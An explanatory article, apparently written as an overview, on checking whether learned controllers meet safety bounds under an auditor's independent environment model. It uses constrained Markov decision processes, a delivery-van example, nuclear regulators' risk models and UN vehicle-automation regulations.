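# Checking AI safety constraints under models other than the developer's own

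## What is checked, and why one model is not enough

A developer usually trains an automated system on a simulation or other mathematical model of the place where it will work. Often the same model then serves as the evidence that the system is safe. An auditor or regulator can instead check whether the system keeps to a safety limit under a different model, one that the auditor or regulator wrote or chose. The theory for this comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and from formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically. Some industries have used independent models for longer. The US nuclear power regulator, for example, has kept its own risk models of reactors for more than twenty years. Researchers have worked out much of the mathematics for learned controllers, such as software that steers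 a robot or picks a route for a van, but most of the models needed to check general-purpose AI agents do not exist yet.

### Reward, cost and the safety bound

Suppose a firm's software sends delivery vans by one of two roads. A trip by the fast road earns 10, a trip by the slow road earns 6, and either can end in an accident. The software's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. One policy is "always take the fast road", and another is "take the fast road on a random half of trips". An *environment model* is a mathematical description of what each action can lead to in each situation, and with what probability. For the vans, it can be just two numbers, the chance of an accident on each road. A model for a robot arm has to cover many situations and how each action leads from one to the next.

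Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) lists the usual parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p$ of reaching each next state after a given action in the current state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

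Nothing so far keeps the vans from crashing. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each accident rarely guarantees that they won't, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment. An agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the penalty is on the wrong scale. Suppose the fast road has an accident on 0.1% of trips and the slow road on 0.05%. A penalty of 100 leaves the fast trip worth 9.9 and the slow one 5.95, so every van still takes the fast road. The penalty would have to exceed 8,000 to make the slow road better, and then every van would switch at once. With accident rates of 1% and 0.1%, the switch would come at about 444, so a penalty that works for one set of rates can be far too weak for another.

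The standard alternative keeps harm in an account of its own. A *cost* is a number that counts harm or risk, apart from the reward, and the *safety bound* $d$ is the most that the policy may run up. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP, which the literature traces to work by Altman in 1999. In the notation of As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, the problem reads

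$$\max_{\pi} \; J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and $C_p(\pi)$ the expected discounted sum of costs, when policy $\pi$ runs in a world that behaves as $p$ describes. Berducci and Grosu set the cost to 1 when a step violates a safety requirement and to 0 otherwise. $C_p(\pi)$ then reflects a probability of failure, discounted over time, and people outside the field can debate what $d$ should be. For the vans, an accident costs 1, each trip is a single step, and $d$ is 0.005, so on average at most one trip in 200 may end in an accident.

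A policy's expected cost depends on the model used to evaluate it, because the model affects the *occupancy measure*, which is how often, in expectation, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Up to a constant factor, the expected cost is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the cost of that action in that state. A driving policy may hardly ever encounter ice under one model and encounter it daily under another, so two people who agree on what counts as harm can still disagree on whether the policy is within the bound.

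### Three things behind one symbol

The letter $p$ stands in the formula twice, once for the reward and once for the cost. Developers commonly put the same simulator in both places, and it is easy to take that simulator for the world as well. It helps to keep three things apart:

- The *developer's model* is the environment model on which the developer trained the system or estimated its performance.
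- The *auditor's model* is the environment model, in the hands of an auditor or regulator, on which the safety bound must hold.
- The *deployment environment* is the real world in which the system runs. Neither model describes it exactly.

*Model mismatch* is any difference between two of these three. Most research on it concerns the gap between simulator and world, and involves no auditor. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) warn that a policy which kept its constraints in training may easily break them in a real environment, because the environment changes over time, the simulator was imperfect, or somebody attacks the system. As and colleagues add another cause, which is that developers often train on many randomised versions of a simulator and bound only the average cost. If half the versions have an accident rate of 0.1% and half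 have 0.9%, the policy meets a bound of 0.5% on average, but its accident rate will be nearly twice that bound if the world resembles the worse half. As and colleagues observed this kind of unsafe transfer in their experiments, including some on physical robots.

An auditor with a separate model changes the problem itself. Write $J_D$ for reward under the developer's model and $C_A$ for cost under the auditor's. The developer now has to solve

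$$\max_{\pi} \; J_D(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_A(\pi) \le d$$

The same policy $\pi$ appears in both the objective and the constraint, so the developer cannot submit a cautious policy for the audit and then run a bolder one. This division of labour is natural because a road-safety auditor does not need to know what a delivery earns. Splitting the models, however, removes some of the structure that lets linear programming solve the ordinary constrained MDP. The real cost, $C_*(\pi)$, is not in the formula because nobody can compute it in advance.

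Robust constrained MDPs require the policy to satisfy its bound under every model in a set, typically the models within some distance of the simulator. Sun and colleagues use this requirement, as does the more recent *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026). In the two-model problem, the bound must hold under one specified model, which may be far from the developer's. If that model lies outside the set, a robust guarantee does not cover it.

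### The fleet on three models

The vans' accident rates differ across the two models and the real roads:

| | Fast road | Slow road | Overall rate, every trip fast | Overall rate, 4/9 of trips fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Auditor's model | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Deployment environment | 3% | 0.2% | 3% | 1.44% |

On the developer's model every van may take the fast road. The accident rate is then a fifth of what the bound allows, and the reward is 10 per trip. On the auditor's model the same policy has twice the permitted rate. Let $f$ be the share of trips by the fast road. The auditor's condition is

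$$1\% \times f + 0.1\% \times (1-f) \le 0.5\%$$

which gives $f \le 4/9$. The best policy that passes sends a random 4/9 of trips by the fast road and earns $10 \times 4/9 + 6 \times 5/9$, or about 7.78 per trip. Sending every van by the slow road would also pass, but would earn only 6.

The firm then runs this policy on real roads, where its accident rate is $3\% \times 4/9 + 0.2\% \times 5/9$, or about 1.44%. Over 10,000 trips, the vans have about 144 accidents, while the bound allows 50. The auditor's arithmetic was correct, but the check established only that the policy meets the bound on the auditor's model. Fulton and Platzer (2019) make the same point about formal proofs of safety in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Such proofs hold only with respect to a model, and they describe a proof for control software in one well-modelled environment as necessary but not sufficient.

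Even with a model that was wrong by a factor of three on the fast road, the audit cut accidents by more than half, while lowering the reward by 22%. Without the audit, the firm would have sent every van by the fast road and had about 300 accidents. An auditor with the true figures would have allowed the fast road on just under 11% of trips, for a reward of about 6.43.

Two features make the fleet easier than most real cases. One trip has no effect on the next, so the occupancy measure is 4/9 and 5/9 under every model. The two models also agree on what each road earns. Usually neither is true for a robot or a power-grid controller.

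### The case for a separate model

The developer gains 2.22 per trip if the check uses the developer's accident figures instead of the auditor's. Those figures may still be honest, because small probabilities are hard to estimate and several estimates may be defensible. If the accident rate on the fast road were 0.1%, a hundred trial trips would probably pass without an accident, but the same would happen about 37% of the time if the rate were 1%. A developer with that record can choose the lower figure in good faith, and has a financial reason to do so.

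Even an honest and careful developer faces what Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call simulation optimisation bias. Training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator's errors favour it. Muratore and colleagues show that the selected policy's score is too optimistic on average, even if the simulator's errors are not biased in either direction. Similarly, if a planner has noisy estimates of the accident rate on ten roads with the same true rate and picks the road with the lowest estimate, that estimate will usually be too low.

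Testing a policy on the simulator it was trained on repeats the error, because the flaw that helped the policy in training is still there. A model that somebody else built from other data probably has its flaws in other places. Muratore and colleagues studied reward in balancing machines, not safety costs, but the reasoning applies to any estimate that an optimiser uses to select among options, including estimates from the auditor's model once the developer trains against it.

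A limit of 0.5% has no practical meaning until somebody specifies the model under which it must hold. The same limit permits every trip by the fast road under the developer's model, but fewer than half under the auditor's. Choosing the model is therefore a large part of setting the limit, and where the public bears the risk, there is a good argument that a public body should do both. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) partly support this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose splitting a safety guarantee into a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Ideally, they say, collective deliberation would settle the risk criteria, and the world model would be open to audit because it shows the designers' assumptions.

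But Dalrymple and colleagues place the burden of demonstrating safety on developers, and their scheme does not require a second party to write the model. A serious alternative is for experts to go through the developer's model line by line and correct it. This would use the developer's better data, and it may satisfy the demand for accountability if the reviewers can publish what they find. It would be less effective against shared errors, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's model will more easily notice a wrong number in it than a hazard it leaves out.

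### What it costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to consider cost when weighing these options. Both the NRC and the plant owners use probabilistic risk assessment to work out what can go wrong in a reactor, how likely it is and what would follow. The owners have their own models, and the NRC maintains a standardised one for each operating reactor. *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017), a report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, describes how an NRC steering committee, concerned about the annual expense, had staff examine the alternatives in 2016. The committee dropped the idea of using the owners' results because it feared that doing so would compromise the agency's regulatory independence.

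NRC staff estimated that running the owners' models would cost the agency $6.5 million to $16.9 million in fiscal year 2019, compared with $5.4 million for keeping its own. For 2025, the estimates were $4.9 million to $6.6 million and $4.5 million. The agency would have had to handle more than seventy models, and the industry used at least four different software packages. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because the staff never finished the analysis and the owners were reluctant to share detailed costs.

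An auditor of learned controllers should expect a heavier burden than the NRC's. The NRC already had its models and a national laboratory under contract to maintain them. A new auditor has to compete with developers to hire people who can build a model. It also needs data, and the developer will have more of it, because the firm that runs the vans sees every trip, while the auditor sees only what the firm reports or what the auditor can afford to measure.

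Some critics would go further and doubt that anyone can model a complicated world well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. That seems right as a defence of writing assumptions down, but it is less persuasive as a reason for a party with poorer data to write a second set.

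The second model can also be wrong, in either direction. If the developer's figures for the fleet had been right, sending every van by the fast road would have led to about 10 accidents in 10,000 trips, well inside the bound. The audit would have reduced that to about 7, but also cut the reward by 22%. Some in the nuclear industry make a similar complaint. According to the NRC Inspector General, they regard the agency's models as conservative, meaning that equipment failures in them are more likely to end in damage to the reactor core. NRC staff answered that the differences come largely from boundary conditions and input assumptions, not from the models themselves. That does not settle who is right, because different inputs alone can change the result. The two fleet models have the same form, and whether every van may take the fast road depends on which inputs are used.

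The NRC treats its own models as fallible. Its *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* includes a process for feedback, error tracking and changes, and the agency benchmarks its models against the owners'. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* likens the owners' models to speedometers and the regulator's to radar guns, and reports that the NRC has put considerable effort into understanding the differences and, where appropriate, narrowing them. These comparisons can catch mistakes on both sides. However, the agency keeps its own models for their independence, and the comparisons reduce some of it, because each adjustment towards an owner's figure makes the two models more likely to share a mistake.

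## Writing the safety bound and the auditor's model

The fleet's bound of 0.5% is an average over trips. An auditor could instead limit the chance that a van ever has an accident, the chance on each trip, or the harm on the worst days, and a policy can meet one of these limits and break another. The form of the bound also affects what the auditor's model has to contain, so it makes sense to choose it first.

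### Five forms of bound

Suppose the vans must also keep their distance from the vehicle in front. A shift lasts 100 minutes, and each minute a van drives too close adds 1 to the cost. Two policies break this rule in different ways. The *scattered* policy has a 1% chance of driving too close in any minute, whatever happened before. The *clustered* policy drives too close throughout one shift in 100, at random, and keeps its distance on the other 99.

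| Bound | Formula | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost: at most 1 minute per shift | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 1$ | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Probability of ever failing: at most 5% of shifts | $\Pr(C\ge 1)\le 0.05$ | 63%, fails | 1%, passes |
| Limit at every step: at most 2% for the next minute | $\Pr(c_{t+1}=1\mid h_t)\le 0.02$ for all $t$ and $h_t$ | 1%, passes | 100% once it has begun, fails |
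| Worst 5% of shifts: at most 5 minutes on average | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C)\le 5$ | 3.4, passes | 20, fails |
| Whole trajectory: at most 0.5% of shifts with ten such minutes in a row | $\Pr(\Psi(\tau)=0)\le 0.005$ | almost 0, passes | 1%, fails |

Here $c_t$ is the cost in minute $t$, $C$ is the total cost for the shift, and $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to minute $t$. The *trajectory* $\tau$ is the full record of the shift, and $\Psi(\tau)$ is 0 if that record breaks the rule and 1 otherwise. All probabilities come from the auditor's model. The formulas leave out the previous section's discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident at step 500 would count for less than 1% of an accident at the start, and such discounting is harder to defend for harm than for reward.

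Most research on constrained MDPs uses the expected total. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a policy can satisfy such a bound while violating safety in every single run. A van that drove too close for exactly one minute of every shift would do just that. They would rather limit the probability that the system ever leaves a set of safe states $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ between step 0 and step $T$:

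$$\Pr\Big(\bigcap_{t=0}^{T}\{S_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\}\Big)\ge 1-\delta$$

A bound on the expected number of unsafe steps can stand in for a bound on the probability of failure, but not the other way round. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that averages at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run fails in at most a share $\delta$ of runs. To guarantee the 5% in the table this way, an auditor would have to cut the permitted average from 1 minute per shift to 0.05. That rules out the clustered policy, even though its failure probability is only 1%, so the substitution can reduce reward. Chen and colleagues show that the loss is at most $\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, provided that the developer can choose among all possible policies. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which reward falls as the average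 bound is tightened.

A limit on the chance of ever failing needs a time span, and the choice of span can decide which policies meet the limit. On the auditor's model, the policy that sends 4/9 of trips by the fast road has a 0.5% chance of an accident per trip, but a 99% chance of at least one accident in 1,000 trips. Sending every van by the slow road still gives a 63% chance over 1,000 trips. If the auditor allowed only 5% over that span, the firm would have to leave its vans in the depot. This kind of limit suits irreparable harm, where even one failure is too many.

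A limit at every step prevents a policy from offsetting a dangerous stretch with a long safe one. Åslund and Lomuscio (2024), in *Pilot Experimentation for Safe Exploration and Side-Effects Avoidance*, write regulators' limits as per-step limits in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "in the next state, harm has probability at most $q$". They based these limits on medical trials, where researchers may start with three participants, wait to see whether side effects appear, and exclude groups such as pregnant women. Their formulas therefore have parameters for the length of the wait, the number of people harmed and the groups that count.

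If a policy picks actions at random, the auditor must also decide whether to measure risk before or after the random draw. Before the draw, each van in the fleet has a 0.5% chance of an accident, which meets the 0.5% limit. After the draw, vans on the fast road have a 1% chance, which exceeds the limit, so only vans on the slow road pass. A person who lives beside the fast road or drives on it might reasonably prefer the later measurement.

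The average over the worst outcomes usually goes by the name *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For the worst share $\alpha$ of shifts, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{z}\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

where the best $z$ is the cost at which the worst share begins. For the clustered policy $z$ is 0, and the formula gives $1/0.05 = 20$. One can check this by hand: among the worst five shifts in a hundred, one has 100 bad minutes and four have none. CVaR is useful where harms differ in size. For single trips on which an accident always costs 1, it adds nothing, because at these accident rates the worst 5% of trips include all the accidents and the result is just the accident rate multiplied by 20.

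Some safety rules can be broken only over a whole trajectory, not at a single moment, so they need requirements that cover the whole trajectory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) point out that the usual cost depends only on the current state and action, which fails when the state leaves out something relevant. For example, if the state holds only position and speed, such a cost cannot capture a rule that drivers must take a break after four and a half hours. If the auditor adds a clock to the state, an ordinary cost is enough. Where nobody can write the rule down, Low and Kumar train a neural network on trajectories that people or programs have labelled safe or unsafe, and then require that the network predicts a minimum share of trajectories to be safe. In their experiments, a policy that looked only at the current state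 could not fully comply, so it also needed a summary of the past. For a public limit, adding a clock seems better where possible, because a developer can dispute a written rule more easily than a network's score.

So far, the limit on the right-hand side has been taken as given. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study the case in which the limit is unknown, as with the safe dose of a new drug, and the system estimates it while running. A pessimistic version of their method makes the estimated limit stricter by the width of its error margin, and an optimistic version makes it more lenient. The total violation over $T$ runs can still grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average violation per run shrinks towards zero while harm continues to accumulate. An auditor may accept a limit that varies with conditions, such as a lower speed limit in fog, but has good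 reason to fix in advance the rule that sets the limit.

### The Seldonian form

So far the bound applies to one policy under one model. A developer, however, finds its policy by running a training method on data, and with unlucky data even a careful method can return a bad policy. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, put the requirement on the method. Let $D$ be the data, $a$ the training method and $a(D)$ the solution it returns, and let $g$ be a function that is positive for unsafe solutions. They require

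$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

and call such a method *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. For the fleet, $g(\pi)=C(\pi)-0.005$. With $\delta$ at 5%, a firm that repeated the whole exercise with fresh data many times would end up with a policy above the limit at most one time in twenty. So $\delta$ has nothing to do with the chance of an accident on a trip. A Seldonian guarantee needs both numbers.

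Thomas and colleagues reject requiring that a policy be safe with probability $1-\delta$, because a given policy either meets the limit or does not, so the probability is 0 or 1. They also reject a constraint on the agent's own belief, given the data, that the policy is safe. Suppose each unsafe policy has a probability $\delta$ of looking safe by chance. If $\Theta$ is the set of candidates, the probability that at least one unsafe candidate looks safe can be as high as $\min\{1,\delta|\Theta|\}$, and the training method may well pick that one. With $\delta$ at 1% and 50 candidates, all unsafe, the bound is 50%, and if the errors are independent the probability is about 40%. The same selection effect inflates a policy's score in its own simulator.

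The argument covers beliefs based on likelihoods or on the usual statistical bounds. A Bayesian belief computed from a correct prior stays valid however many candidates the method has searched, but the auditor would have to trust the prior, which the developer would probably supply.

Thomas and colleagues meet the requirement by splitting the data. Their method chooses a candidate using only one part and tests it on the other. If an upper confidence bound on the harm exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found". In 200 trials on simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, it never returned a treatment that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, whereas a comparable standard method often did. Their method could usually improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

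Thomas and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which for costs between 0 and 1 adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the average cost over $n$ trials. To show an accident rate below 0.5% at $\delta = 5\%$, the firm would need about 60,000 test trips without an accident, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only 598. Thomas and colleagues also suggest approximate tests such as Student's t-test, but these are dangerous for rare harms. A sample without accidents has no variance, so the t-test gives an upper bound of zero even after only ten trips.

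If the test trips come from the auditor's simulator, 60,000 of them are easy to generate, and the guarantee then applies to the auditor's model. Using that model also weakens one of Thomas and colleagues' objections to chance constraints, older methods that limit the probability of harm directly. They object that the user seldom knows the distribution of situations the system will face. An auditor's model supplies one, though it may be wrong. A result of "No Solution Found" is useful only where there is a safe fallback. The fleet can use the slow road, but a vehicle already in traffic cannot simply do nothing.

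### Choosing what goes into the model

The auditor's model needs every variable that the cost depends on and every variable that changes the chance of harm enough to matter. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Assuming independence helps keep the number down. Åslund and Lomuscio assume that what happens to one participant in a trial does not affect another, so one small model can be used for all of them. The fleet model relies on the same assumption about trips, which would be false if the vans diverted to the slow road caused congestion there.

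The developer's and auditor's models can have different states, but the same policy has to run in both, so they must share its actions and observations. Each model has a rule specifying which observation the system receives in each state, and the policy's action depends only on these observations. The auditor can include hazards that the system cannot detect. If the policy depends on something that the auditor's model lacks, such as the value of a parcel, the auditor has to add it. Time steps must also match, or one party needs a rule for translating an action such as "take the fast road" into a sequence of steering commands.

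Suppose the auditor's 1% accident rate for the fast road is an average over dry and icy days. One day in ten is icy, and the rate is 0.5% on dry days and 5.5% on icy ones, while the slow road stays at 0.1%. Software that cannot detect ice does no better than before. With a reliable thermometer, it can use the fast road on every dry day and the slow road on every icy one, for an accident rate of 0.46% and a reward of 9.6 per trip instead of 7.78. But if the thermometer misses half the icy days, the rate rises to 0.73% and the policy fails. An auditor who models the roads but accepts the developer's claims about the sensors could approve this policy by mistake. For a car that steers by camera, the auditor needs either simulated images or a separate model of how often, and how badly, the camera software misjudges distances.

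The probabilities can come from physics, records or expert judgement, and most models will mix them. Physics is best for quantities such as stopping distances. Records give frequencies, and aviation researchers use radar tracks this way to build models of aircraft encounters, but records contain few examples of the events the auditor most needs to estimate. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes a search through a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving over two years. The search found 685 cases of a vehicle cutting in dangerously, only three of which were crashes. Expert judgement fills such gaps, and the auditor should publish the reasons for each number so that others can challenge it.

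Records have another weakness, which *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes for models that AI systems learn from data. Such a model may predict well because it has picked up a correlation between poor visibility and collisions, but an assurance argument has to establish what would happen if visibility got worse or the system acted differently. If dispatchers have always kept vans off the fast road in snow, the records will show few accidents there in snow, and a model fitted to them would reward a policy for sending vans onto that road when it snows. Zou therefore asks for explicit assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal structure, and proposals for world models of general-purpose AI will need them too.

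### One model or several, accurate or pessimistic

When the auditor is unsure of the probabilities, it may be more honest to require the bound under every model in an *uncertainty set*, as robust constrained MDPs do. In the most common kind, the *rectangular* set, the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ holds the possible distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Independence makes the worst case easy to compute, because one can look for the worst distribution at each state and action separately. For a memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, the worst-case cost from state $s$ satisfies

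$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

A rectangular set is convenient but can be too strict, because it includes combinations of rates that may never occur together. Suppose the auditor puts the accident rate between 0.5% and 2% on the fast road and between 0.05% and 0.2% on the slow one. The worst case in the rectangular set is 2% and 0.2% at once, so at most 1/6 of trips may use the fast road. But the uncertainty may be about which road the through traffic takes. If it takes the fast road, the rates are 2% and 0.05%, and if it takes the slow road, they are 0.5% and 0.2%. With only those two models in the set, up to 3/13 of trips may use the fast road, or about 23% instead of 17%.

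Neither set contains the real roads, where the fast road's rate is 3%. The policy from the rectangular set would have a real accident rate of about 0.67%, still above the bound but less than half of the 1.44% that the single model allowed. Thomas and colleagues make a related criticism of robust methods, that most work well only if the user can name a small set of environments that very probably contains the true one. An auditor with poor data will struggle to do so, and a set wide enough to be safe may rule out every useful policy.

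An auditor could also build in caution by making a single model deliberately pessimistic. This is simpler and may work for a hazard with an obvious dangerous direction. But pessimism about one hazard can favour behaviour that is dangerous in another way. If every pedestrian in the model might step into the road, a van will pass the check by braking hard and often, and a model without following traffic leaves out the rear-end collisions this causes. Hidden margins also make the limit hard to interpret, since a 0.5% limit on a model that doubles every risk is equivalent to a limit of about 0.25% on the real risk. It is usually clearer to make the model as accurate as possible and put the caution into the bound or a stated uncertainty set, where both sides can see how much there is.

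It is harder for an auditor to be independent of the developer's data than of its staff. If the auditor estimates accident rates from the developer's own trip reports, any accident the developer failed to record will be missing from both models. The auditor can avoid this by using police and insurance records, public driving studies and its own measurements, though the developer may have trained on the public data too. As in the Seldonian safety test, the auditor can also hold some data back so that the developer cannot fit its policy to the data used to test it. A regulator that publishes its whole model loses this protection but makes its audits more predictable.

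### UN Regulation No. 157: a reference driver

Car makers already face a check of roughly this kind. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering for long periods without driver input. These systems may operate on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and traffic in opposite directions is physically separated. The regulation came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

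The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what counts as preventable, an annex uses the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If the reference driver $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ avoids the crash in scenario $w$, the automated system must avoid it as well:

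$$\text{crash}(\pi,w)\le\text{crash}(\pi_{\text{ref}},w)\quad\text{for every scenario } w$$

where $\text{crash}$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The regulator's model thus has two parts, the motion of the vehicles and the behaviour of the reference driver, and the driver sets the bound. The annex attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, so the comparison gives no accident rate. A separate general duty to avoid any collision that the system can safely avoid remains, even where the reference driver would crash.

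The annex offers two versions of the driver for guidance and does not rank them.

| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Begins to react to a cut-in | when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | when checks on sideways and forward distance both find a risk |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to evaluate the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Maximum braking | 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² for a developing risk, up to 6 m/s² for a critical one |
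| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to the maximum | 12.65 m/s² per second |
| Further condition | collision less than 2 s away at current speeds | keeps 2 m as the safety distance at standstill |

A car with automated lane keeping is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s). Another car, travelling at 10 m/s in the next lane, starts from the middle of its lane and moves sideways towards the first car's lane at 1 m/s. When the second car is 0.375 m off centre, the gap between the cars is 20 m and shrinking by 10 m every second.

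Model 1 begins to react at this point. In the 1.15 s before it brakes, the gap falls by 11.5 m to 8.5 m. The gap falls by another 5.5 m while the braking builds up, which leaves just under 3 m with the cars still closing at 7.7 m/s. At full braking, the driver needs $7.7^2/(2\times 7.6)$, or about 3.9 m, to stop closing on the other car. The cars therefore collide at a difference in speed of about 14 km/h, and the scenario counts as unpreventable. To avoid the collision, the gap would have had to be about 21 m when Model 1 began to react.

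Model 2 reacts sooner. Its sideways check compares the time until the other car reaches the lane-keeping car's path with the time the lane-keeping car needs to close the gap and pass. With 1.7 m between the sides of the two cars, each 4.5 m long, these times are 1.7 s and a little over 3 s, so the check finds a risk as soon as the sideways movement starts. The gap is then 23.75 m. The forward check compares it, less the 2 m safety distance, with

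$$d_{\text{unsafe}}=20\times 0.75+\frac{20^2}{2\times 6}-\frac{10^2}{2\times 7}\approx 41\text{ m}$$

where 7 m/s² is the hardest braking that the model expects of the other car. The gap is far below 41 m, so the driver brakes at 4 m/s² or more after 0.75 s, with 16.25 m left. Even at 4 m/s² it needs only about 14 m. The same scenario is therefore preventable, and a system that crashed in it would be excused under model 1 and at fault under model 2.

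This result depends on small differences, since model 1 would just avoid the crash if it reacted a tenth of a second faster. But Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for model 1's values, although JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association, has published some background. That is an awkward origin for a benchmark that car makers have to meet. The second model comes from the European Commission's research centre, whose paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* applies both models to motorway driving.

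Olleja and colleagues tested the two driver models on 38 real near-crashes from the US study in which another vehicle cut in. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at constant speed until the model triggered braking, then let the model control the car. The human drivers had avoided all 38 crashes. Model 1 generally braked later than they did and crashed in three cases, while model 2 braked much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. They conclude that model 1 is not competent and careful enough, that model 2 is too careful, and that both need substantial improvement before they are suitable for a regulation.

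The sample somewhat favours the humans, since a near-crash is by definition a case in which the driver avoided a crash. The earlier study that supplied the cases had also removed distracted drivers and those who swerved instead of braking. A competent and careful driver might still crash in three of 38 emergencies chosen without regard to outcome. But model 1's late braking does not depend on how the cases ended, and a system judged against a driver who brakes late can be excused for crashes that attentive people avoid. It is safer to assume too much skill in a reference driver than too little. Model 2 errs in that direction, but it requires early braking that may be unnecessary and may disrupt the traffic behind.

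On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion technical regulation cover automation from level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, to level 5, where no human is needed. Both keep the comparison with a competent and careful human driver, and both ban systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. The ban helps an auditor because a check on one policy would no longer apply if the policy changed.

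The new rules place more weight on the manufacturer's own argument. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools meet credibility criteria. Where a safety case rests on the manufacturer's simulations, the authority reviews the developer's model instead of supplying its own. That may be unavoidable for cars that drive everywhere, because three motorway scenarios cover very few of the situations they will meet. But somebody still has to specify how a competent and careful driver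 would behave in all the others, and if the manufacturer does, it writes part of its own safety bound.

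## Checking a finished system against the bound

Once the auditor has a bound and a model, the developer submits a finished policy and the auditor decides whether it passes. This is easier than training because the policy no longer changes. The auditor can reach a verdict in four main ways, which require different things from the developer.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
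| Exact computation | The policy's choice in every state, and a model small enough to list | Whatever gets lost in simplifying a large policy or model |
| Simulation | A copy of the policy to run, and a simulator | Failures too rare for the number of runs |
| Reweighted logs | The developer's records, and the probability of each recorded step under both models | Events that never happen on the developer's model |
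| Certificate | The policy, and a function that the developer supplies | No failures on that model, but a safe policy may come with a certificate that fails |

### Solving for the failure probability

Combining the policy with the auditor's model $p_A$ leaves a *Markov chain*, a model in which nothing remains to be chosen:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p_A(s'\mid s,a)$$

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a system now in state $s$ will ever fail. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 once the task has ended safely. In every other state, it is the average of its values in the possible next states:

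$$F(s)=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\,F(s')$$

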